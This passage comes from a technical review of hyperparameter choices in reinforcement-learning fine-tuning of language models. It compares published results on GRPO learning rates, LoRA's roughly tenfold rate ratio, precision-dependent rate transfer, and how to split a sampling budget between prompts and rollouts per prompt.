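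The main experiment consisted of 18 runs that varied the learning rate, the KL penalty, the clipping range, the seed and the starting model. The agent read each page as text. Gan and colleagues tested every trained agent on 11 tasks with five versions of each, 55 episodes in all, and compared it with the supervised agent on the same episodes. They accepted a difference as credible only if its 95% interval excluded zero. The intervals came from resampling whole tasks, since episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. These are the results without a KL penalty, starting from the supervised agent:

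| Learning rate | Success | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.1% | – |
| 3e-6 | 52.7% | +3.6 (0.0 to +10.9) |
| 5e-6 | 49.1% | 0.0 |
| 1e-5, three seeds | 33.3% | −15.0 (−20.9 to −9.5) |
| 2e-5, two seeds | 0.0% | −49.1 (−62.7 to −36.4) |

Training at a learning rate of 5e-6 had no measurable effect. At 1e-5 the agent succeeded about a third less often, and at 2e-5 it never succeeded. The agents trained at these two higher rates failed because they wrote invalid output. None of the 18 runs credibly improved on the supervised agent.

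To check whether the training code worked, Gan and colleagues kept the code, reward and recipe and changed only the tasks. They chose ten tasks on which the supervised agent succeeded more often when it sampled its actions at random than when it always took the most probable one. In the best run, success rose from 20% to 42%, a gain of 22 points with an interval of 8 to 40. Part of that gain may come from picking the best of six runs, but five of the six gained at least 12 points. Training at the low learning rate, which had made no difference on the first set of tasks, raised success by 12 to 18 points on these.

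Gan and colleagues explain the contrast by pointing out that GRPO learns from sampled attempts. On the original 11 tasks, the agent succeeded in 32% to 38% of sampled attempts, compared with 49% when it took the most probable action, so sampling offered no better behaviour to copy. If they are right, the first experiment measures how much harm each learning rate does when there is little to gain, but doesn't identify the best rate for learning.

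The learning rate at which training collapsed also depended on other settings. At 2e-5, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 prevented the collapse, but the resulting agent matched the supervised one on every episode, so the penalty had also prevented any visible learning. With a gradual warm-up followed by a cosine decay, the agent's performance dipped and recovered instead of collapsing. With groups of 16 or 32 rollouts, the agent failed sooner at high rates. Higher rates also harmed an 8-billion-parameter model by a statistically credible margin, but the harm was not statistically clear when screenshots replaced text.

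Gan and colleagues then looked for the damage by copying groups of original weights back into a model trained at 1e-5. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, restoring the attention layers raised success from 11% to 37%, and restoring the feed-forward layers raised it to 40%. The supervised agent scored 37%. Restoring random sets of weights of the same size gave 19% on average. The token embeddings had moved farthest, but restoring them raised success only to 14%, so how far weights move is a poor guide to where the damage is. In the models trained at 2e-5, restoring any single group was not enough to repair the agent.

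### How far the studies disagree

Published learning rates for training all of a model's weights differ by about a factor of ten. Verma gives 5e-7 to 1e-6 as a safe range for a 14-billion-parameter model and warns that 1e-5 makes small models collapse by about step 30. Hou's 1-billion-parameter model did best at 1e-5, and two longer runs at that rate were still working after 200 steps, although their entropy had fallen from 0.72 to about 0.11. Miahi and Belilovsky trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters at 3e-6 and found that rates above roughly 5e-6 destabilized GRPO.

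The best learning rate for a model can depend on the metric. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) reports a GRPO learning-rate sweep on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on slightly outdated rollouts. A rate of 5e-6 gave the best accuracy on MATH500 and the best chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 16 attempts, but average accuracy over those 16 attempts was higher at 1e-5.

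| Source | Model and task | Best or safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Xiao and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 1e-6 (constant) | accuracy falls above 1e-6 |
| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* | OLMo-2 1B, GSM8K | 1e-5 | 3e-5 |
| *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* | Qwen3 1.7B, mathematics | 5e-6 or 1e-5 | – |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 0.5B to 7B, mathematics | 3e-6 | above about 5e-6 |
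| Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 4B, web tasks | 3e-6 to 5e-6 | 1e-5 |
| Verma | 14B | 5e-7 to 1e-6 | 1e-5 for small models |

The first two rows are the most informative because both cover small models trained on the same dataset, yet their best learning rates differ by a factor of ten. The two studies also differed in model family, prompt, group size and KL penalty, so it is unclear which of these changed the best rate. The comparison is still evidence against a single best learning rate for all models.

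A rate of 1e-6 comes closer to working for all of them, since none of these studies reports a collapse there. Training at that rate can be slow, though. Even at 3e-6, Hou's model was seven points behind when the sweep ended.

### LoRA needs a higher rate

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

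where $A$ has r rows, $B$ has r columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The number r is the rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, while a LoRA addition of rank 1 has 8,192. Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so that the addition is zero at first.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The lab ran reinforcement-learning sweeps with the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and with Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger mathematics dataset. With each method at its own best rate, LoRA matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of rates. In separate supervised sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models, the fitted ratio of LoRA's best rate to full fine-tuning's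 was 9.8.

Reusing a learning rate therefore causes errors in both directions. Someone who switches a script from full fine-tuning to LoRA and keeps the old rate will train far too slowly and may conclude that LoRA is a weak method. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* describes this as a common mistake. In the other direction, using a LoRA rate of 1e-5 for full fine-tuning means training at a rate that damaged the web agent.

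Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results in TRL, reports a GRPO test on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Over 500 steps, rank-1 LoRA with a learning rate of 1e-5 and full fine-tuning with a rate of 1e-6 produced matching reward curves. The test used only one rate per method, so it supports the tenfold ratio as adequate but cannot show that it is the best.

Nobody has a good explanation for why the ratio is about ten. Thinking Machines Lab tried to derive it and got the model's hidden size (the number of values that represent each token inside the model) divided by 2α. For a hidden size of 4,096 and α = 32, that gives 64, more than six times the observed ratio. An older copy of the primer recommended a ratio of 20 to 100 depending on model size, and the current one recommends about 10. The ratio also seems to depend on run length. While $B$ is close to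 zero, changes to $A$ hardly affect the output, so LoRA learns slowly at first and faster later. For runs under about 100 steps, the company suggests a ratio of around 15, based on what it calls anecdotal evidence.

### Rank and initialization

The rank itself matters surprisingly little under the usual α/r scaling. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out why, and found other common LoRA configurations in which the rank does matter. (Nan Chen, the first author here, is not the Chen of the Qwen-2.5 sweep.)

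Their analysis replaces Adam with a simpler optimizer that moves every weight up or down by exactly η. The analysis also requires each update to change a layer's output by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as the model gets wider. In full fine-tuning, each output is a weighted sum of n inputs, where n is the layer's width. If all n weights move by η in the helpful direction, the output changes by about ηn. To keep that change constant as n grows, η must fall as 1/n.

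In LoRA with $A$ random and $B$ zero, the r values that $A$ passes to $B$ each change by about ηn, and the entries of $B$ grow to about η. The output adds up r such products and multiplies them by a scaling factor, which Chen, Villar and Hayou call the multiplier and write s here. The resulting change is

$$s \cdot r \cdot \eta \cdot \eta n = s\,\eta^2 r n$$

Keeping this constant requires $\eta \propto 1/\sqrt{s\,r\,n}$. The best rate therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{r}$ when $s = 1$, so that quadrupling the rank halves it, but does not depend on the rank when $s = 1/r$. If $s = 1$ and $B$ starts random while $A$ starts at zero, the change is about $\eta n$, as in full fine-tuning.

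| Configuration | Best rate as rank r grows | Best rate as width n grows |
|---|---|---|
| A random, B zero, multiplier 1 | falls as 1/√r | falls as 1/√n |
| A random, B zero, multiplier 1/r | constant | falls as 1/√n |
| B random, A zero, multiplier 1 | constant | falls as 1/n |
| Full fine-tuning | – | falls as 1/n |

The last two rows suggest that a learning rate tuned with LoRA could carry over unchanged to full fine-tuning if $B$ is initialized randomly. Chen, Villar and Hayou tested this with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K. The best rates for different ranks were close together in both configurations where the theory predicts this. With $B$ random, they also matched the best rate for full fine-tuning. The sweeps moved in factors of two, so the rates match to within about a factor of two.

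In the same test, reinforcement learning was more sensitive to a poor learning rate than supervised training was. Rates that were too low or too high substantially reduced the final reward and made runs take two to four times as long.

The theory is hard to reconcile with the tenfold rule. Thinking Machines Lab used the second configuration in the table, apart from the constant α. For that configuration, the theory predicts that the best LoRA rate should fall as 1/√n and the best full fine-tuning rate as 1/n, so their ratio should grow as √n and double between widths of 2,048 and 8,192. The company's fit to 14 models found no such growth. However, a factor of two is hard to detect in sweeps with coarse steps, so the data may be compatible with both the theory and the rule. The tenfold ratio applies to one common way of setting up LoRA, and with $B$ random and a multiplier of 1, the right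 ratio is about one.

### Tinker's formula

A formula that predicts the best rate from facts about the model would make most sweeps unnecessary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, part of the documentation for Tinker, offers one:

$$\eta = 5\times10^{-5} \cdot M \cdot \left(\frac{2000}{H}\right)^{P}$$

H is the model's hidden size. M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. The exponent P is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. The formula gives these values:

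| Model | Hidden size | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 4.9e-5 | 4.9e-4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 2.9e-5 | 2.9e-4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 4.7e-5 | 4.7e-4 |

Doubling the hidden size lowers the recommended rate by 42% for a Llama model but by only 5% for a Qwen model. How the best rate changes with size in one family is therefore a poor predictor of how it changes in another. Tinker's *get_lr* function applies a family-specific formula of this kind. According to its documentation, only Llama and Qwen have calibrated versions, and the function returns an error for any other model.

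Thinking Machines Lab tested the formula on supervised fine-tuning with different datasets, batch sizes and LoRA ranks. The predicted learning rates gave a loss within 0.5% of the best from a full sweep. This doesn't show that the formula works for reinforcement learning.

The company's advice on reinforcement learning is inconsistent. One guide, *RL Hyperparameters*, recommends starting from the supervised values and scaling the rate with the square root of the batch size. A later tutorial with the same title recommends starting at 1e-5 and gives a range of 1e-6 to 1e-4. For LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives 2.9e-4, which is 29 times that starting value and almost three times the top of the range. For reinforcement learning, the formula's value is probably best used as the upper limit of a sweep.

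Even for supervised training, the newer documentation relies less on predicting the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab's *SL Hyperparameters* advises users to run a small sweep instead of guessing, and lists results for models outside the two calibrated families. The best tested rate was higher for a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model (1e-3) than for a 30-billion one (4e-4). The difference hardly matters, because the larger model's loss was only 0.2% higher at 4e-4.

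### Training only some of the layers

The best rate also depends on how much of the model is trained. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, use this relationship to reduce the compute needed to find a good rate. Their method, TipSweep, tries several rates while training only the last of the model's transformer blocks (the repeated layers that make up most of a language model), then converts the best rate into one for training all the blocks. The conversion depends on how the computer stores the weights.

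Training code normally computes in BF16, a 16-bit number format with a precision of two to three decimal digits. Many trainers also keep a master copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format, and add the updates to that copy. Others save memory by adding updates directly to the BF16 weights, where rounding can erase them. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight there must move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different value. If steps of 3e-6 are added directly to the BF16 weight, each one rounds back to the starting value and the weight never moves. An FP32 master copy accumulates these steps, so about 20 in the same direction are enough to change the BF16 value.

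Most steps are too small to change a BF16 weight. At a learning rate of 3e-6, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same from one update to the next. Their trainers kept FP32 master copies of the weights, so the changes still accumulated. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports that in robot-control models trained without master copies, rounding erased 79% to 99% of the updates at a learning rate of 1e-4 and 96% to 99.95% at 1e-5.

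To derive their two rules, Chen, Villar and Hayou assume that the best learning rate reduces the loss by about the same amount per step however many blocks are training. They call this stable loss reduction. To a first approximation, the reduction in one step is

$$\eta \cdot D_k \cdot \varphi(\eta)$$

Here $D_k$ is how much the loss would fall per unit of learning rate if k blocks trained without rounding, and φ is the fraction of that effect that remains after rounding. Their measurements indicate that each block contributes about equally, so $D_k$ grows in proportion to k.

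With an FP32 master copy, rounding loses essentially nothing and φ = 1. The reduction is then proportional to ηk, so the learning rate η must fall as 1/k to keep the reduction constant as k grows.

With direct BF16 updates, φ itself depends on the learning rate. A step of size η can change only weights smaller than a few hundred times η. Halving η halves that threshold. Since weights close to zero are spread fairly evenly, it also roughly halves the number that move at all. That makes φ proportional to η, so the reduction is proportional to η²k and the learning rate must fall as $1/\sqrt k$:

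$$\eta_k \propto \begin{cases} 1/k & \text{with an FP32 master copy}\\ 1/\sqrt{k} & \text{with direct BF16 updates}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the best rate for the last block alone is 3.2e-5, and the model has 32 blocks. With an FP32 master copy, the rate for the whole model is 3.2e-5 / 32 = 1e-6. With direct BF16 updates, it is 3.2e-5 / √32 = 5.7e-6. The wrong rule makes the rate too high or too low by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. Here, using the BF16 rule with an FP32 master copy would put the rate in the range where Miahi and Belilovsky's training became unstable.

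If rounding causes the difference between the rules, removing its bias should remove the difference. Chen, Villar and Hayou tested this with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates are preserved on average. The best rate again fell roughly as 1/k. Most of their evidence comes from supervised training and from training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. For one supervised 6.7-billion-parameter coding model with 32 blocks, the converted rates were 7.6e-6 with FP32 and 6.1e-5 with BF16. Despite the eightfold difference, both versions scored 64.0% on the HumanEval coding test.

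Their RLVR test covered one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks, and one dataset, GSM8K. They trained with GRPO for 100 steps, using 128 problems and 16 rollouts per problem at each step, and chose the best rates by training reward. If the best rate is proportional to $k^b$, the theory predicts b = −1 for FP32 and −0.5 for BF16. The fitted values were −0.80 and −0.57. The two precisions reached similar rewards at their best rates.

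The two exponents differ in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. From one block to 32, the fitted learning rate falls 16-fold for FP32 and 7.2-fold for BF16. Using one precision's exponent for the other would therefore make the rate wrong by a factor of about 2.2 in this experiment, instead of the predicted 5.7. Chen, Villar and Hayou suggest that noise flattened the FP32 slope, because several neighbouring rates gave almost equal rewards. With a single sweep on one model, it is hard to know whether noise is the whole explanation.

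TipSweep also saves less computation in reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the frozen blocks produce the same output for a given text in every trial, so the trials can share that computation. This made a search over 20 rates, including the final full run, about ten times faster than 20 full runs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses in each trial, and the frozen blocks have to process them separately. The conversion from a last-block rate to a full-model rate also applies only within one model, so someone who has found a rate for Llama would have to search again for Qwen.

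## Batch size and rollouts per prompt

Generating responses typically takes 60% to 80% of a training run's time, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The number of responses that a run samples is therefore a convenient measure of its size. This sampling compute is

$$C = P \times n \times M$$

where P is the number of prompts per step, n is the number of rollouts per prompt and M is the number of steps. The total batch B is P × n. With 32 prompts and 8 rollouts, a budget of one million responses pays for about 3,900 steps. With 32 prompts and 512 rollouts, it pays for only 61.

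More steps let the model learn from responses it wrote after its latest improvements. More prompts make an update depend less on which problems happened to be in the batch. More rollouts make a group more likely to contain both right and wrong answers, or a solution the model rarely finds.

For a fixed total batch, more rollouts mean fewer prompts. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the gradient between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ its variance between rollouts for the same prompt. The variance of the batch's average gradient is then roughly

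$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{P\,n}$$

Changing from 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each to 16 prompts with 64 each makes the prompt term eight times larger but doesn't change the rollout term, because P × n is still 1,024. By this formula alone, one rollout per prompt would be best. GRPO needs more than one because it scores each rollout against the others in its group.

### Groups without a signal

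If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that all n rollouts earn the same reward, so that the group teaches nothing, is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

| Solve rate p | n = 2 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 98% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 0.6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time is as likely to give no learning signal as one that it solves 5% of the time.

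These figures favour large groups less clearly when compute is held equal. Suppose 64 rollouts are available for prompts with a 5% solve rate. One group of 64 is usable 96% of the time, while eight groups of 8, each on a different prompt, give 2.7 usable groups on average. Both allocations produce 3.2 correct answers in expectation. Almost every correct answer lands in a group that also contains a wrong one, so on hard prompts the rollouts wasted by small groups are nearly all wrong answers.

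Group size also changes how strongly each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if k of n rollouts are correct, GRPO's update for that prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions of weight change that make the correct and the incorrect responses more likely. The factor in front is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one success in eight, and zero for a unanimous group. On average it is smaller in small groups than in very large ones. With 8 rollouts, a prompt with a 50% solve rate gets 93% of its large-group strength, while a prompt with a 5% solve rate gets only 54%. To reach 95% of that strength, the easier prompt needs 11 rollouts and the harder one 69.

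Adam compensates for a uniform drop in gradient size, but not for a change in how much each prompt contributes to the gradient. Small groups of rollouts therefore shift training towards problems of medium difficulty.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts is known. They estimate that 44% of groups of 8 would be silent, 32% of groups of 16, 23% of groups of 32 and 17% of groups of 64. These estimates include the 11.2% of problems that the model answered always or never correctly in 64 attempts, which are counted as silent at every group size. That share is probably too high, because a problem with a true solve rate of 1% has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts.

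The silent share also changes during training. In a simulation with 6,000 toy prompts, Bay and Yearick found that it rose towards 100% as the simulated policy mastered the prompts. A group size that works well early in training may therefore work poorly later.

*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) points out that if a fraction Φ of groups is usable, trainers that replace silent groups with fresh ones need about P × n / Φ responses per step. With 44% of groups silent, that is 1.8 times the nominal batch. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, refilling the batch gave the fastest learning per step but required 3.5 times as many samples.

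### The learning rate for a larger batch

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but under Adam the model benefits fully only if the learning rate η rises too. Suppose a weight's average gradient is g, and the gradient from a single response scatters around it with standard deviation s. The noise in the batch average is then $s/\sqrt B$. While this noise is much larger than g, Adam divides by about $s/\sqrt B$, so the average step is $\eta g\sqrt B/s$. A run that samples N responses takes N/B steps, and its total progress is

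$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{\eta g\sqrt B}{s} = \frac{\eta g N}{s\sqrt B}$$

If the learning rate stays the same, a batch eight times larger makes the model learn √8 ≈ 2.8 times more slowly per response. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size cancels this slowdown.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested this square-root rule on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A grid search at B = 1,024 (128 prompts with 8 rollouts) chose a learning rate of 1e-6. They then raised the rollouts to 64, for a batch of 8,192, and compared three rates:

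| Rule | Learning rate at B = 8,192 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1e-6 | slower learning |
| Square root | 2.8e-6 | best of the three |
| Linear | 8e-6 | unstable |

The comparison covers one model and one larger batch, but the main experiments apply the rule well beyond that range, with learning rates from 5e-7 at a batch size of 256 to 8e-6 at 65,536.

The rule also implies that a default learning rate should depend on the number of responses per update. TRL and veRL both default to 1e-6. If Cheng and colleagues' value of 1e-6 at 1,024 responses held for other models, the default should be 2.5e-7 for TRL, which uses 64 responses per update, and 1.4e-6 for veRL, which uses 2,048.

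Beyond some batch size, called the critical batch size, progress per response starts to fall. Once the noise is small compared with g, Adam divides by about the size of g, so each step has length η regardless of batch size. Under the square-root rule, progress per response then falls as 1/√B. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, square-root scaling kept GRPO's learning curves aligned until the batch reached 2,048 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 16,384 responses.

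That threshold can change with the learning rate, even for the same model. *Two Clocks* measures how many more responses a batch eight times larger needs to reach the same score, and writes the ratio as $8^\alpha$. If α = 0, the larger batch needs no extra responses, and if α = 1, it needs eight times as many, so it saves no steps. Under the square-root rule, the critical batch shrinks as the starting learning rate grows, so a batch that is efficient at a learning rate of 1e-6 may be wasteful at 5e-6.

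The experiments in *Two Clocks* mostly ran without gradient clipping, because a fixed cap on the gradient's length affects small batches more often. Their gradients are noisier and therefore longer. With the usual cap of 1.0, the square-root rule may not have its predicted effect.

### The best group size grows with the budget

Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide a given budget among prompts, rollouts and steps. They used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main sweep, on the Qwen2.5 model, covered 32 to 1,024 prompts per step and 8 to 2,048 rollouts per prompt.

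The Easy set has about 6,000 mathematics problems that the Qwen2.5 model solved in 30% to 60% of 16 attempts. The Hard set has about 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts. To keep the runs feasible, the experiments capped the total batch at 65,536 responses for Easy and 16,384 for Hard. They used entropy and KL terms only on the Easy set because those terms made training on the Hard set unstable.

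For each group size, a fitted curve relates the score on 300 held-out problems to the number of responses sampled. The best group size for a given budget is the one whose curve is highest at that budget. Scores with small groups rose quickly and then levelled off, while scores with larger groups rose more slowly at first but kept rising.

The best number of rollouts per prompt rose with the budget. With 32 prompts per step on the Easy set, it levelled off at 512, and larger groups of up to 2,048 never did better. On the Hard set it levelled off at a smaller value, and runs with 512 rollouts ended with worse results. Measuring the budget in tokens instead of responses gave nearly the same curve.

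Smaller groups work better for hard problems, even though groups on these problems most often give no learning signal. Cheng and colleagues explain that with large groups, most rollouts go to problems the model cannot yet solve at all. Smaller groups leave room for more updates on the hard problems it can sometimes solve.

Large groups also helped in different ways on the two sets. Cheng and colleagues sampled four answers to each test problem and measured how often at least one was right (best@4) and how often all four were (worst@4). On the Easy set, larger groups were best for worst@4, so the extra rollouts mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On the Hard set, larger groups were best for best@4, so the extra rollouts helped the model solve new problems. On a third set, which contained problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts, best@4 kept improving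 with larger groups, while worst@4 was highest at a group size of 64. The best group size therefore depends on whether the user wants the model to solve a problem at least some of the time or every time.

### Why not simply take more steps?

For a single problem, theory favours steps over rollouts. Cheng and colleagues treat each possible response as an option with its own adjustable probability. After t updates with n rollouts each, the gap to perfect performance is at most of the order of

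$$\frac{a}{n\,t} + \frac{b}{t}$$

where a and b are constants. More rollouts shrink only the part that comes from noise, while more steps shrink both parts. At a fixed value of n × t, the best choice would be one rollout and as many steps as possible.

Real training covers thousands of problems, and an update that helps with one can harm another. Cheng and colleagues compared 8 and 128 rollouts per prompt on the Easy set at equal compute. With 8 rollouts, success rates drifted towards the extremes, and some problems that the model had originally solved at least 30% of the time ended near zero. Progress was more even across problems with 128 rollouts. On the Hard set, the larger groups left fewer problems completely unsolved.

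A larger group also gives a more precise average reward, but the added precision made little difference. In one run, Cheng and colleagues computed the average from 256 rollouts per prompt but trained on only a random 64 of them. This run did about as well as one that sampled only 64, and worse than one that trained on all 256. They conclude that large groups help through broader exploration. However, training on all 256 also averages the gradient over four times as many responses, so lower gradient noise could also explain the benefit.

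The number of prompts mattered less than the group size. On the Easy set, the validation score varied by 9.2% across group sizes but only by 1.9% across numbers of prompts. On the Hard set, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%. Each score is based on four sampled answers to each of 300 problems, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of up to 1.4 points, and much of the variation on the Hard set could be noise.

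When the total batch is fixed, Cheng and colleagues advise using more prompts in a short run and more rollouts per prompt in a long one. The best number of rollouts per prompt rose smoothly with the number of steps on the Easy set, but on the Hard set it rose, fell and rose again. If none of these settings is fixed, they advise choosing the number of rollouts per prompt based on the budget, using the smallest number of prompts that trains stably, and using the rest of the budget for more steps.

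### Whether the best group size transfers

The upward trend held on all three models and on mixtures of easy and hard problems, with larger groups outperforming groups of 8 at high budgets. It also appeared with PPO and with CISPO, a variant of the clipped objective, although Cheng and colleagues did not retune those methods.

The best number of rollouts per prompt did not transfer between settings. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it stopped rising at 256, and runs with 512 overfitted: their validation score fell while they kept learning the training problems. For the Qwen3 and Llama models on easy problems, the validation score stopped improving or fell at 128 rollouts, so the value of 512 from the Qwen2.5 experiment would have been too large for either model.

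The best n also seemed to fall with more prompts per step, to as low as 16 at 1,024 prompts. The cap on the total batch may explain this. On the Hard set, 1,024 prompts with 16 rollouts each already reach the cap of 16,384 responses, so the sweep could not have tested a larger n.

### Larger batches and unchanged groups in ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues varied the total batch size and the group size separately while training an 8-billion-parameter model with their ScaleRL recipe. The table gives each run's fitted asymptote and the compute it needed to reach half its total gain.

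| Total batch | Rollouts per prompt | Asymptote | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 16 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 768 | 16 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| 768 | 8 | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 768 | 24 | 0.590 | 3,054 |
| 768 | 32 | 0.595 | 2,936 |

(One passage describes the largest batch as 2,048 prompts. The other batch sizes count responses, and only 2,048 responses would fit the stated increase of about 2.5 times over 768.)

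The batch of 2,048 learned much more slowly than the batch of 768, but its predicted ceiling was 0.035 higher, which exceeds the 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues treat as noise. The predicted ceilings for the batches of 512 and 768 are indistinguishable. If the starting pass rate was between 0 and 0.4, the fitted curves for 768 and 2,048 cross between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours. With a smaller budget, the batch of 768 would have been the better choice.

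The learning rate may explain part of the slow start. Khatri and colleagues list a single rate of 5e-7 and mention no adjustment for batch size. The square-root rule would have raised it to about 8e-7 for the largest batch.

Larger batches also improved scores on outside tests such as AIME. With small batches, scores on those tests stopped improving while the score on held-out training problems was still rising. Entropy fell almost identically at batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, so it does not explain the difference.

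Changing the group size from 8 to 32, with the total batch held at 768, made little difference. The asymptotes differ by at most 0.025, slightly more than the noise margin, but they don't rise or fall steadily with group size. Khatri and colleagues call the choice second-order at moderate batch sizes and expect that clearer differences might appear at 2,000 responses or more. ScaleRL also leaves silent groups out of the loss and stops using prompts once the model solves them 90% of the time, which may make small groups less of a disadvantage than in plain GRPO.

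This result looks inconsistent with the importance that Cheng and colleagues give to n, possibly because the two experiments cover different ranges. Khatri and colleagues compared values within a factor of four, while Cheng and colleagues tested values across a factor of 256 and found much of their gain with groups of 64 or more.

The number of responses per step also differs. At a total batch of 768, a group of 512 would leave room for only one prompt. Even the 32-rollout run had only 24 prompts per step, fewer than the 32 where Cheng and colleagues began their main sweep. With 32 prompts, their increase from 8 to 512 rollouts per prompt also raised the total batch from 256 to 16,384. Some of the benefit they attribute to larger groups may therefore come from larger batches, whose benefit Khatri and colleagues measured.

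The two studies are compatible if n matters little between 8 and 32 in a batch of several hundred responses, but matters more in long runs with thousands of responses per step. Nobody has tested this by running both sweeps with the same recipe.

### Dividing 256 responses on six model-dataset pairs

In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of prompts and the number of rollouts per prompt while holding their product at 256. They tried every power of two, from one prompt with 256 rollouts to 256 prompts with one rollout each. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, each separately on GSM8K and on MATH.

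Thirty-two prompts with 8 rollouts each was the best split, or close to it, on all six pairs. Xie and colleagues also varied each number while holding the other fixed. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with settings written as prompts × rollouts.

| Model and dataset | 256 × 1 | 32 × 1 | 32 × 8 | 32 × 64 | 128 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 40 | 48 | 56 | 65 | 61 |
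| Llama, GSM8K | 54 | 56 | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 66 | 65 | 71 | 73 | 71 |
| Qwen, MATH | 30 | 30 | 34 | 37 | 36 |
| Llama, MATH | 31 | 31 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| OLMo, MATH | 20 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 22 |

(For 32 × 1, they generated seven extra responses per prompt to compute the advantage and trained only on the first.)

At the same total batch, moving from 256 prompts with 1 rollout each to 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each added between 1 and 16 points. The Qwen model on GSM8K gained the most and OLMo on MATH the least. The best split was the same across these settings, but its effect varied so much that testing only OLMo on MATH would suggest the split doesn't matter.

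Going from 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt, with 32 prompts per step, required eight times as many responses. This raised Qwen's GSM8K score by 9 points but changed scores for the other model-dataset pairs by only −1 to +4 points. Quadrupling the number of prompts instead changed scores by −2 to +5 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so changes of one or two points on it are within the noise. The recipe lists a fixed learning rate of 1e-6, so the models may have learned less from the larger batches than they could have.

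The agreement across six pairs is good evidence that 8 rollouts per prompt is adequate for a batch of 256 and models of about a billion parameters. It provides little evidence about larger batches, which would fit more than four prompts even with 64 rollouts each.

### How small a group can be

Several results suggest that much smaller groups are enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that groups of 2 matched groups of 16 on GSM8K, MATH and coding tests with an eighth as much generation. This is less surprising than the no-signal formula suggests, because a success in a group of 2 is wasted only if the other rollout also succeeds. On a prompt with a 5% solve rate, 95% of successes still provide a training signal.

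Small groups make training less steady. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared groups of 2, 4 and 8 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the objective fluctuated most with groups of 2. A critic could reduce this noise without more rollouts, but *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) warns that an imperfect critic can point the update in the wrong direction, an error that a larger batch cannot correct.

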